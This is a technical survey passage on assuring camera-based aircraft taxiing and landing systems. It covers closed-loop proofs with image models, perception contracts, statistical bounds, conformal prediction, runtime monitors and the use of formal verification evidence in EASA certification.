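Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute much of the looseness to the generator's extra numbers. These have no physical meaning, so engineers set their range wide, and the verifier has to cover images that no camera would take. Their deterministic world model generates an image from the state alone and always produces the same image for a given state. They train it to match the real image, especially the pixels that influence the controller, and to lead the controller to the same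 command as the real image would.

The method was tested on a simulated braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The bounds on how well each system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But the method left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds in a version of the braking problem with four varying quantities.

Having only one image per state is a serious limitation for an aircraft, because the model can't show the same runway position in both sun and shade, so a proof covers only one of them. Using the controller in training is also risky. When Geng and colleagues put too much weight on matching the controller's commands, the images became up to 11 times less accurate even though the commands still agreed. They avoided this with a much lower weight, but an image model trained for one version of the controller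 may be wrong for the next.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the extra numbers and give them physical meanings, such as the lighting. A range of values then corresponds to a range of conditions that an operational design domain could list. On taxiing images that the models had not seen in training, theirs was more accurate than the generators of Katz and colleagues:

| Image model | Weights and biases | Pixel error | Structural similarity (1 = identical) |
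|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Smaller network trained to imitate it | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

For taxiing, they compared only the images. Their proofs are for the braking car, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Using the earlier GAN for greyscale images, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting states safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Using their own colour image model, they either proved safety or found a failure in just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. Nearly all the remaining cells were still untried.

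Unrolling decided only three of the greyscale cells, and the reason it helped so little is not yet known. The most productive method worked partly backwards from a collision. It calculated which earlier states could lead to one, then showed that the car could not be in any of them. This proved 3,774 cells safe, more than all the other methods together.

### Contracts that limit the perception error

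To prove that the aircraft stays on a safe path, engineers need to know how wrong the network can be, but they may not need an image model to find out. Sayan Mitra, Chiao Hsieh and colleagues have developed this idea into perception contracts. A contract lists the acceptable network outputs for each aircraft state and set of conditions. Engineers prove that the aircraft is safe whenever the outputs meet the contract, and then test whether the outputs from the real camera and network meet it.

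The error limit can vary with the state. In the hand calculation, d was 0.5 m everywhere. Suppose the contract instead allows an error of 0.5 m plus a fifth of the aircraft's distance from the line. At 8 m, the network may be wrong by 2.1 m. The worst case becomes:

|e′| ≤ (1 − k) · |e| + k · (0.5 + 0.2 · |e|) = (1 − 0.8k) · |e| + 0.5k

The distance now settles within 0.625 m instead of 0.5 m. The network has to be accurate near the line but can make larger errors further out, where the controller mainly needs the correct steering direction.

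A contract must allow enough error for the network to meet it, but not so much that the safety proof fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that adjusts the contract using both test data and the safety requirement. Earlier work had covered lane keeping, with 3 state variables. The paper applies the new method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates, in systems with 6 and 12 state variables.

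The result is a set of states and conditions in which the aircraft can touch down safely. The analysis also identifies conditions that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. A developer could use both findings to set the limits of the operational design domain.

The weakness of this approach is that engineers can test the contract on only a sample of images, so Santa Cruz and colleagues describe the guarantees of such methods as probabilistic. A high pass rate is also hard to turn into a probability of a safe landing. If a network meets its contract on 99% of images, the failures might be isolated frames that hardly affect the path, or they might all come from the last few seconds of approaches into low sun. A proven limit on the pose error would remove this uncertainty if its assumptions held for real images.

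### Measured error rates instead of worst cases

The hand calculation can prove Boeing's 1.5 m requirement only if d is below 1.5 m. TaxiNet's distance estimates were off by an average of 1.185 m on 11,108 images from Boeing, so its largest errors almost certainly exceed 1.5 m. But an aircraft still stays near the line if large errors are rare and don't all steer it to the same side.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far. They divide its distance from the line into five bands and its heading into three. For each true value, they count how often TaxiNet gives each answer. The table shows the result for heading.

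| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model randomly draws estimates of distance and heading at the measured rates, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and simple rules give the aircraft's next state. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an unsafe state.

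For example, if an aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, several combinations of wrong estimates would make the controller turn right, with a total probability of 26.6%. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The chance that the controller turns it right again is 3.7%, and in this model a second turn exceeds the permitted heading of 35 degrees. The chance of exceeding the limit this way in the first two steps is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. This figure comes from a model with only three headings and is not a prediction for Boeing's aircraft.

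The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. TaxiNet processes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, far larger than those in the taxiing and landing proofs that use image models. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps. In the analysis, adding a runtime monitor that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong lowered the probability of an error.

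The error rates come from a limited sample, so the team also calculated confidence intervals. This took much longer, and they couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out every kind of error that had not appeared in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the 3/p formula for failure-free tests, the true rate could still be about 0.14%.

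A more serious problem is that the model treats the error at each step as independent of the last. Suppose wrong commands occur 1% of the time in bright light and 20% of the time in the dark, and half of all taxi runs are in the dark. The overall rate is 10.5%, which gives a 0.12% chance of three wrong commands in a row. But a run that starts in the dark usually stays dark, and the chance of three in a row is then 0.8%. The average over all runs is therefore 0.4%, more than three times the model's figure. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) improves on this by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and building a separate table of error rates for each. Shadows, worn markings and other lasting conditions would each need similar treatment.

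### Searching for failures in simulation

In falsification, engineers search for an unsafe path instead of trying to prove that none exists. A program varies the starting position, weather and time of day in a flight simulator, runs the complete system, and uses the results to choose what to try next.

The 2020 study used a tool called VerifAI to trace TaxiNet's failures to ordinary conditions. Retraining removed most of the failures, though not those at the runway crossing. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) applies falsification to landing.

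A search has practical advantages over a proof. It can test the full-size network on detailed images, and it needs no simplified image model beyond the simulator. When it finds a failure, engineers can replay the run and change one condition at a time until they find the cause.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. If the aircraft fails in one of every 10,000 combinations of conditions, 4,000 random simulations would miss every failure about two times out of three. A directed search usually does better, but it can still concentrate on the wrong conditions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry note that the VerifAI study could find counterexamples but could not prove the system correct.

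The braking car is a rare case where random sampling and proof can be compared. Akinwande and colleagues report that random sampling found most of the car's failing paths. They then proved that every cell without a known failure was safe. The sampling had therefore been very effective, but nobody could have known that until the proofs were finished. A landing aircraft's state has many more variables than the car's two, so the same number of samples would cover its possible states far less densely.

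### How much depends on the image model

The main objection to closed-loop proofs is that they rely on a model of the camera's images instead of the real camera. If the model omits a shadow that confuses the network, the aircraft can leave the runway even though the proof is correct. Akinwande et al. and Geng et al. both accept that their guarantees apply only to the system with the image model in place of the camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise learned image generators because researchers have checked them only on samples. Their own geometric model has an exact formula, but it simplifies the runway to two perfect white lines.

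Every safety analysis uses models, but the equations for how an aircraft moves are easier to check than a model of what its camera sees. The motion depends on a fairly small number of measurable quantities, and engineers can check the equations in flight tests, whereas a camera image depends on everything in view, so engineers have no complete list of conditions to check.

The image model can be imperfect, as long as the network's outputs on its images are close to those on real camera images. Let m be the largest difference between the network's outputs for a real image and for the model's image of the same state. If the network's error is at most d on the model's images, it is at most d + m on real ones. In the hand calculation, with d = 0.5 metres and m = 0.3 metres, the aircraft still settles within 0.8 metres. The proof then applies to the real aircraft, with a slightly wider bound.

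Nobody has proved such a limit for a real camera. Engineers could compare the model's images with recordings from many taxi runs and approaches, but this would only give them the largest difference in their sample. A wet runway or an unfamiliar airport might produce a larger one. Geng and colleagues propose, as future work, a related statistical limit on how far the real system's path could differ from the modelled one.

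## Statistical evidence and in-flight monitoring where proofs do not reach

Fog, a wet surface or an unfamiliar runway can produce images that no verified set includes. Developers can estimate from a sample how often the system will fail on such images. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network in flight and triggers a fallback when the network's output looks unreliable. Both methods give weaker assurance than a proof, but they can be used with full-size networks and real images.

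### Why nobody can check every image

A system with few enough possible inputs needs no statistics, because a computer can check all of them. Christensen and colleagues did this in August 2026 for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. As in ACAS Xu, small neural networks replace a large table of correct advice. The turning system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the climbing system has nine with 4,053,465 each, for a total of about 38.6 million points.

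The team ran the networks at every grid point in the table and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the list has no entry. This combination of list and networks is called a safety net. The networks were right on 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, and the list corrects the rest, so the advice matches the table at every grid point. Between grid points, the software rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest one, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of this rounding.

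The same approach fails for even a tiny camera image. The Airbus object classifier has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The climbing system took about 46 microseconds per query on an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking its 36 million points would take half an hour, and checking every possible image would take about 10²⁴⁵⁴ years.

Even with unlimited computing time, engineers couldn't check every image against a table of correct answers, because no such table exists. They could instead put a grid over the aircraft's possible positions and orientations, as Santa Cruz and colleagues did for their pose estimator. But the image also depends on the weather, the light and the surroundings.

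### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much performance can drop on new images. These bounds hold with a stated probability, and only if the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that the same conditions occur at the same rates. A bound based on clear-weather approaches therefore provides no assurance in fog.

Some bounds depend on the complexity of the network. The classic one in EASA's concept paper would require about seven billion images for a detector with two million weights. It is so loose because it has to hold for every network with that architecture, including one that has memorised its training images. Newer bounds use properties of the particular trained network, such as how far engineers can compress it, but they are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet,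 a standard collection of everyday photographs, for a network whose measured accuracy was 65%.

They recommend bounds that depend only on test results, and they calculate one for Daedalean's landing system. Its second network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the point where the side lines would meet, and an uncertainty for each. The team divided every error by its predicted uncertainty and assumed that the results follow a bell curve. The average error on new images then differs from the average in the test by no more than:

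gap ≤ z · σ / √n

Here n is the number of independent test images, σ is the spread of the scaled errors, and z depends on the required confidence. A z of about 5.8 leaves less than a one in 100 million chance that the bound is wrong. With that z and a cautious σ of 5, a million images give a gap of 0.029.

The team did not have a million test images, so they assumed that a million would give the same error figures as their validation set. Collecting those images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. The team also excluded one runway on which the network had a systematic error, which was probably caused by too little training data. That runway is the most informative one in the set about how the system will perform on unfamiliar runways.

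The images would also have to be independent. The system operates from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. At 70 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in about 87 seconds and the camera takes about 525 images, so a million images would come from roughly 1,900 approaches. If each approach counts as a single trial, the gap grows from 0.029 to about 0.66, or two thirds of the predicted uncertainty.

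Even a tight bound of this kind limits only the average error and the spread, while accidents are more likely to result from rare, large errors. The measured errors departed from the bell curve mostly at the extremes, so the assumption that they follow it is least reliable for those large errors.

### Estimating a failure rate with guided simulation

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. By the 3/p rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 runs without a failure. With importance sampling, engineers simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur in service, then reduce the weight of those results to compensate:

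failure probability ≈ average of [failure · p(x) / q(x)]

Failure is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. p(x) is how often conditions x occur in service, and q(x) is how often the engineers simulate them.

Suppose steep approaches make up one landing in 1,000, a tenth of them fail, and no other landing fails. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 200 random simulations would probably find no failures. If half of the 200 are steep approaches, about ten will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, the real share of steep approaches divided by their share in the simulations. The estimate is then 10 · 0.002/200, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

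Engineers don't know in advance which conditions will make a detector fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing which conditions to simulate and applies it to a runway detector. The method fits a statistical model to the completed simulations, predicts how likely the detector is to fail in untested conditions, and uses these predictions to choose the next simulation. Some simulations explore conditions that have hardly been covered, some locate the boundary between success and failure, and others sample regions where the model predicts failure is likely. By combining these aims, the method found more failures, and likelier ones, and estimated the probability of failure more accurately. It needs only a pass or fail result from each simulation, so the size of the network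 doesn't limit it.

The result is an estimate with no guaranteed upper limit, because it omits any group of failures the search never finds. It also depends heavily on p(x). If steep approaches made up one landing in 100, the same simulations would imply a failure rate ten times as high. Moss and colleagues note this about their own figures and suggest learning p(x) from recorded flights. The simulated images must also be realistic enough that the detector fails on them when it would fail on real ones.

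### Adding a margin to runway boxes

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to calculate a safety margin. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to two widely used detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on images from the first version of LARD:

1. Run the detector on a separate set of labelled calibration images, and record how far each side of the true box lies beyond the predicted side.
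2. For each side, choose a margin that would have been large enough on nearly all of these images.
3. In flight, move each side of the predicted box outwards by its margin.

The enlarged box then contains the whole true box with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the failure rate the engineers accept. The study set α at 0.3 and divided it equally among the four sides, so each margin had to be large enough to cover the error on its side in 92.5% of the calibration images.

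This guarantee doesn't assume a normal distribution or require knowledge of how the network works. It does require the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that each of them was equally likely to be the new one. The first image from a foggy approach doesn't meet this requirement if all the calibration images show clear weather.

| Detector and type of margin | Boxes containing the whole runway (target: 70%) | Average margin per side, in pixels |
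|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed number of pixels | 77.1% | 8.8 |
| YOLOv5, proportional to the box | 75.9% | 12.2 |
| YOLOv6, fixed number of pixels | 75.7% | 7.0 |
| YOLOv6, proportional to the box | 73.9% | 9.9 |

Without margins, both detectors scored above 96% on a standard measure that requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. Adding the margins raised these stricter scores to 53–57% and lowered the standard scores only slightly.

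A landing system would need a far higher target than 70%, which requires more calibration images. Because the method divides the allowed failure rate α among the box's four sides, it needs at least 4/α − 1 images, which is 399 for a failure rate of 1% and about 400,000 for 10⁻⁵. Fixed margins are also large compared with a distant runway. YOLOv6's margins add about 18 pixels to a box's width, while the runway in LARD 2.0's sample image is seven pixels wide at 6 km.

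The guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose the box contains the whole runway on 85% of images in good light and 20% of images in low sun, and a fifth of the images have low sun. The overall rate is 72%, so the system meets its target even though it usually fails in low sun. Bougacha and colleagues suggest adding conformal guarantees to their own detection measure, which accounts for the structure of the operational design domain, and this might help to expose such differences. A margin also cannot help when the detector misses the runway entirely, because there is no box to enlarge.

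### Detecting unfamiliar images

All these statistical methods assume that the aircraft will meet the same conditions as those in the data. A monitor can check that assumption in flight by detecting out-of-distribution images, which come from conditions that the development data did not represent. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two ways of detecting such images in Daedalean's system.

One monitor is ordinary software that checks whether the flight is within the system's operating limits. It uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check whether the aircraft is where the system is meant to work. It also measures image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and rejects images outside the permitted range. The limits require visibility of more than 4 km, and thick fog would probably reduce contrast enough for this check to reject the image.

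The other method uses four versions of the network that marks the runway's outline, each trained from different random starting weights. Their outputs should be similar for images like those in the training data, but they may make different mistakes on other images. The software calculates a score from the differences between their outputs and the uncertainty each network predicts, and rejects the image if the score is too high.

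Daedalean tested this second check on crops that its detector had mistaken for runways during flight. The published rates imply that the check accepted 96.4% of genuine runway crops, and that 98.6% of the crops it accepted were genuine. With a looser threshold, it accepted 99.1% of the genuine crops, but about one in eight accepted crops showed no runway. Most of the genuine crops it rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see.

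The test did not include fog, so it is no evidence that the four networks would disagree about a foggy runway. They learned from the same images and could all make the same mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues say a full assessment would have to show that the networks fail in different ways.

When the system briefly stops detecting the runway, the filter can extrapolate the aircraft's position from its recent movement. If detection does not resume, the guidance stops. A pilot can then land by eye, but an autonomous aircraft has to break off the approach or switch to another landing aid.

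### The 2021 test flights

The Florida flights of March 2021 tested neither check, because both were unfinished and switched off. A pilot flew a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. The report's summary gives the number of approaches as eighteen, but its appendix lists twenty.

On the first approach, to a runway included in the training data, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path measured by GPS. The team then flew four approaches to a runway at Vero Beach that was not in the training data. Two went well, but on the other two a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked onto the right one. The filter's uncertainty became very high, so the system gave no guidance. This is how a monitor should respond, but it left the pilot without a landing aid.

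Other failures had more ordinary causes. During sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because its computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, it mistook a river with two bridges for a runway and briefly tracked it.

The second flight began before sunset. The system performed well on another unfamiliar runway, at Vero Beach, despite severe glare. As the light faded, it detected the runway later and later, though still from more than a nautical mile away. On the final landing it did not detect the runway at all, although the FAA pilots on board could still see it. Darkness was outside the system's operating limits, and giving no guidance is a fairly safe failure when a pilot is flying.

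At Vero Beach, the system also underestimated its distance and height because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. A monitor that checks only images could not have caught this error, because nothing was wrong with the image. The descent angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS value, so the error did little harm in this case.

### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

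Valentin and colleagues, from Stanford University and Airbus, use the known shape of the runway to check the network's output. Their network takes a 224-by-224-pixel image crop and produces a heatmap for each runway corner. It locates each corner to a fraction of a pixel by averaging the heatmap positions, weighted by their scores. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard image networks they built it on, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for conventional final layers. All versions processed at least 30 images a second on a laptop.

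The network also predicts a standard deviation for each corner coordinate. Training penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted standard deviation, but also penalises large standard deviations, so the network can't lower its penalty by always predicting high uncertainty. The predictions are calibrated if, for example, the true coordinate lies within the predicted 90% range nine times out of ten. The standard deviations were slightly too small, and the team estimates that increasing each by about 20% would correct this on the validation images.

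Those images were a random fifth of the LARD training data, so the network had probably seen other pictures of the same runways. The study is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar airports. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike those it learned from, so they add a second check, adapted from one that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals:

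1. Calculate the pose that best fits the four marked corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the surveyed corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining difference by the predicted standard deviation, then square the results and add them up.
4. If the total is too large, reject all the corners and raise an alert.

With eight corner coordinates and six pose numbers, the check has only two independent numbers to test. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the chance that a good image's score exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2). A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images, or one every three seconds at 30 images a second. A threshold of 23 rejects one in 100,000, or about one an hour. But if every predicted standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.2, the threshold of 23 rejects a good image about every minute and a half.

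The team tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position, which imitates a mistake the network had made. No possible camera position fits such a runway, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal images. The published test covers only this kind of fault.

The check can't detect errors that are consistent with a different pose. If all four corners are three pixels too far to the right, a small change in heading explains nearly all of the shift and the total stays close to zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a fault becomes undetectable if the corner errors are perfectly correlated. The check would also pass if the aircraft were approaching the wrong one of two parallel runways with the same dimensions.

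### How a monitor can lower the assurance level

The hazard analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues shows how much a reliable warning is worth:

| Failure | With a pilot watching | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of guidance, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |

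If an autonomous aircraft has another way to land, a warning reduces the severity of wrong guidance from catastrophic to minor. In widespread fog it may not have one, even if the monitor correctly rejects every image.

An independent monitor could justify a lower design assurance level for the network, provided the monitor carries the higher level instead. ARP4754B allows this reduction, but EASA currently does not. Daedalean's analysis assigns level A to both guidance and monitoring on an autonomous aircraft, and level C to both when a pilot is watching. Conventional level A assurance is realistic for a short monitoring program that compares four corners with a surveyed runway, because it can have written requirements, traceable code and full test coverage.

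Cima and colleagues object that recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the original task. This applies mainly to monitors that judge the image. Simple software can measure contrast, but it can't tell a river with two bridges from a runway. A set of neural networks might manage this, but it would itself need learning assurance, which currently stops at level C. The corner check avoids judging the image, but it isn't fully independent because it relies on the network's uncertainty estimates. If the network marks a corner wrongly and also predicts a large uncertainty for it, the check may miss the error. Comparing the result with satellite navigation or ILS would be simple and independent, and could detect when the system has locked onto the wrong runway, but the landing would then depend on the equipment that the camera is meant to replace.

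A monitor also has to miss very few faults. Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance once in 10,000 flight hours and the target for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The monitor can then miss at most one dangerous case in 100,000. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 300,000 independent examples of dangerous guidance, and the monitor would have to detect every one. They can generate that many by moving corners artificially, but only for the kinds of fault they have thought of.

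## How a proof becomes evidence for airworthiness

Suppose a runway detector has found the runway in a photograph taken 2 km from the threshold. A verifier proves that every edge of the detector's box stays within two pixels of its true position if the brightness changes by up to 0.05, or about 13 shades of grey. The verifier outputs only the word "unsatisfiable", meaning that no brightness change within that limit moves an edge further than two pixels from its true position. Before an inspector can accept this result as evidence, the applicant has to name the objective it supports, justify the limits of 0.05 and two pixels, and explain what the result means for other photographs. The applicant also has to show that the proof holds for the program on the aircraft and that the verifier is trustworthy.

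Airbus replaced unit tests of ordinary avionics software with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350 programmes, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). Unit tests check small pieces of code one at a time. A written low-level requirement specifies what each piece must do, so a proof that the code meets it can replace the test. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, also lets proofs replace some coverage analysis, provided the requirements specify an output for every possible input. Nobody can write such requirements for a runway detector, so proofs about it need a different role in the certification file.

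### What EASA and Collins Aerospace tried

In 2023, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published a joint study, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, which are all among the agency's learning assurance objectives. EASA's announcement adds the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning that training would produce a similar model if the data changed slightly. In EASA's terms, the brightness proof would support a stability objective.

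ForMuLA's network estimated the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, and maintenance staff on the ground would use the result. It did not read images. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how Collins checked an estimator of this kind against two requirements written as mathematical properties. Stability means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate. Monotonicity means, roughly, that the estimated life should not increase if a sequence of readings shows faster wear.

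Monotonicity is closer to an ordinary requirement than local robustness, because it rules out one kind of wrong answer instead of only limiting how much the answer varies. A similar property for a landing system could be that the estimated distance must fall as the runway gets wider in the image. But an engineer would need an image model to state this property, because "a wider runway" can't be written as a range of pixel values.

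Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible sequence of readings, but Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in their test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which passes approximate ranges through the network, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how much is missed by checking only around those points.

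The bearing estimator also became a benchmark in the verification competition, where the leading tool of 2025 answered every query. But the benchmark's networks take far fewer input values than a camera image contains. EASA's summary names scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on models with high-dimensional inputs.

### What MLEAP found

The next project, MLEAP, ran for two years with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the partners compare three kinds of evidence:

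| What the applicant wants to show | Trials and expert review | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is stable | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| The trained or onboard model is stable | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| The model handles corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistics |
| The system can't reach certain states over time | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
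| The method works at scale | Needs people | Through sampling | Locally |

These are the partners' judgements, not experimental results. The first row conflicts with part of ForMuLA's original aim, because the partners think a training algorithm is probably still too large to analyse formally. A proof applies to only one finished set of weights, so if the team retrains the runway detector, the brightness proof no longer holds and the verifier has to run again.

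MLEAP's three use cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. None involves guiding an aircraft by camera. The partners found that most robustness and stability properties can currently be verified only locally, but they argue that local results can support meaningful validation if engineers choose the properties well. They also describe most verification tools as academic, with a few industrial products emerging.

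EASA expects MLEAP's final report to support its AI rulemaking, and it used the project's early findings in Issue 02 of its concept paper. Issue 02 is similarly cautious about formal methods, so the agency's position has changed little since ForMuLA. EASA accepts formal methods as a way to meet some objectives, but the objectives require more than the methods can deliver. According to Christensen and colleagues, the objectives require evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire ODD, including edge and corner cases.

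### Using proofs to bound errors on new inputs

EASA also asks how much worse a model could perform on new inputs, and formal analysis might help to answer that. A list of assurance methods by Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation by a Collins engineer, includes an analysis of the network's gradients, which measure how quickly its output changes with its input. The analysis gives an upper bound on the output between training points. In simplified form, such a bound leads to a limit on the error:

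error at a new input ≤ error at the nearest tested input + (L + K) · distance

L and K limit how quickly the network's output and the correct answer, respectively, can change as the input changes. Suppose the bearing estimator is wrong by 10 hours at a tested point, and new readings are 0.1 away from that point. If L is 200 hours per unit and K is 100, the error on the new readings is at most 10 + (200 + 100) · 0.1 = 40 hours. A verifier can compute L, but K has to come from knowledge of how bearings wear.

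The distance between even two photographs of the same approach is large when measured in pixel values. No physical law relates a change in these values to a change in the runway's position, so there is no obvious value for K.

*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) proposes combining proofs with statistical bounds. A simplified calculation shows the principle. If m is the share of images in service for which a proof guarantees a correct answer, then:

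overall error rate = (1 − m) · error rate on the remaining images

If m is one half, the overall error rate is half the rate on the remaining images. But if each proof covers a tiny set around one photograph, m is close to zero and the statistical bound hardly improves. The paper's result is theoretical, and it leaves practical use to future work. MLEAP found that existing statistical bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

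### Justifying the limits in the property

The brightness proof is relevant only if 0.05 and two pixels correspond to something on the aircraft. Under DO-333, the applicant has to justify both numbers. The verifier accepts any numbers it is given and does not check whether they are appropriate.

An engineer can partly measure the input limit by pointing the camera at an unchanging target, which shows how much sensor noise varies, and by recording approaches, which shows how much the light changes between frames. Suppose a passing cloud changes the average brightness by 30 shades in some recordings. The proof covers only 13, so the applicant would have to rerun it with a wider limit or exclude such changes from the ODD. Cloud shadows also rarely darken the whole picture equally, and a proof about uniform brightness changes doesn't cover uneven ones.

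The output limit should be based on the next stage of processing. If the software adds a margin of two pixels to each side of the box before cropping, an inspector can check the reason for a two-pixel limit, which makes it easier to defend than an IoU threshold.

Even a justified limit may be a poor guide to the risk of an accident. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA and industry standards, notes that measures of model performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. For example, a certified share of 90% does not mean a failure rate of 10%. The report also recommends defining the parts of the input space where robustness is required. At some distance the runway becomes too small to detect, and near that point a small change in the image should be allowed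 to change the model's output.

### From photographs to the whole operational design domain

In the file, the engineer then has to relate a few thousand photographs to an ODD that contains unlimited possible images. For a network with a few numerical inputs, the engineer can often avoid this step by verifying a whole region of inputs at once. Cofer's presentation describes how the verifier Marabou was used to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away when another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. In a different encounter, where the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance, the aircraft controlled by the network did not turn away, which the developers had not intended.

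An engineer who can't verify the full range can still check whether the data surrounds it. The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. In two dimensions, it has the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new input inside the hull lies between known examples, while one outside it requires the network to extrapolate. If each input has five variables, each with its own range, the ranges form a five-dimensional box, and the hull fills the box once the data includes all 2⁵ = 32 corners.

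For the Airbus classifier's 1,024 pixels, filling the box would take 2¹⁰²⁴ corner images, or about 10³⁰⁸, and almost all of them would be meaningless patterns of black and white pixels. Building the hull only from real photographs doesn't help either. The midpoint between an image of a runway taken at 2 km and one taken at 1 km is a double exposure with two faint runways, not an image taken at 1.5 km. The hull therefore contains many images that no camera would take, and it may exclude a real image taken at 1.5 km.

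Coverage of the operational design domain's physical parameters is easier to measure. Agogino and colleagues suggest tracing each parameter from the system requirements to the data and checking that the data covers the parameter's full permitted range. This can show that the photographs span the stated distances and angles, but Agogino and colleagues call traceability for high-dimensional data a known gap. Cofer suggests that coverage might be measured by scenario instead of by pixel, using scenes that engineers describe in a scripting language and software renders automatically. The result would still depend on whether the scripts include the conditions that cause the network to make errors.

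Applicants therefore have to state the gap openly and present the certified share as statistical evidence, even though each individual result is a proof.

### From the verified model to the aircraft's program

A verifier usually treats a network as a formula with exact numbers, but a processor stores each number with limited digits and rounds after almost every operation. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), a formal method for safety-critical software should therefore also be sound for rounded arithmetic, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the rounded computation violates it.

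Rounding can completely change a result. Single precision, a common number format with about seven significant digits, can only represent numbers near 100 million in steps of eight. Suppose one node adds 100 million to its input and a later node subtracts 100 million. Exact arithmetic would return the original input, but single precision turns 3 into 0 and 5 into 8.

Trained networks rarely contain weights like these, but rounding can still invalidate a proof. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that they could systematically find images for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were wrong because of rounding. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden faulty behaviour that rounding errors caused such a verifier to miss. An aircraft developer has no reason to mount these deliberate attacks on its own product, but they show that a proof with a very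 narrow margin deserves suspicion.

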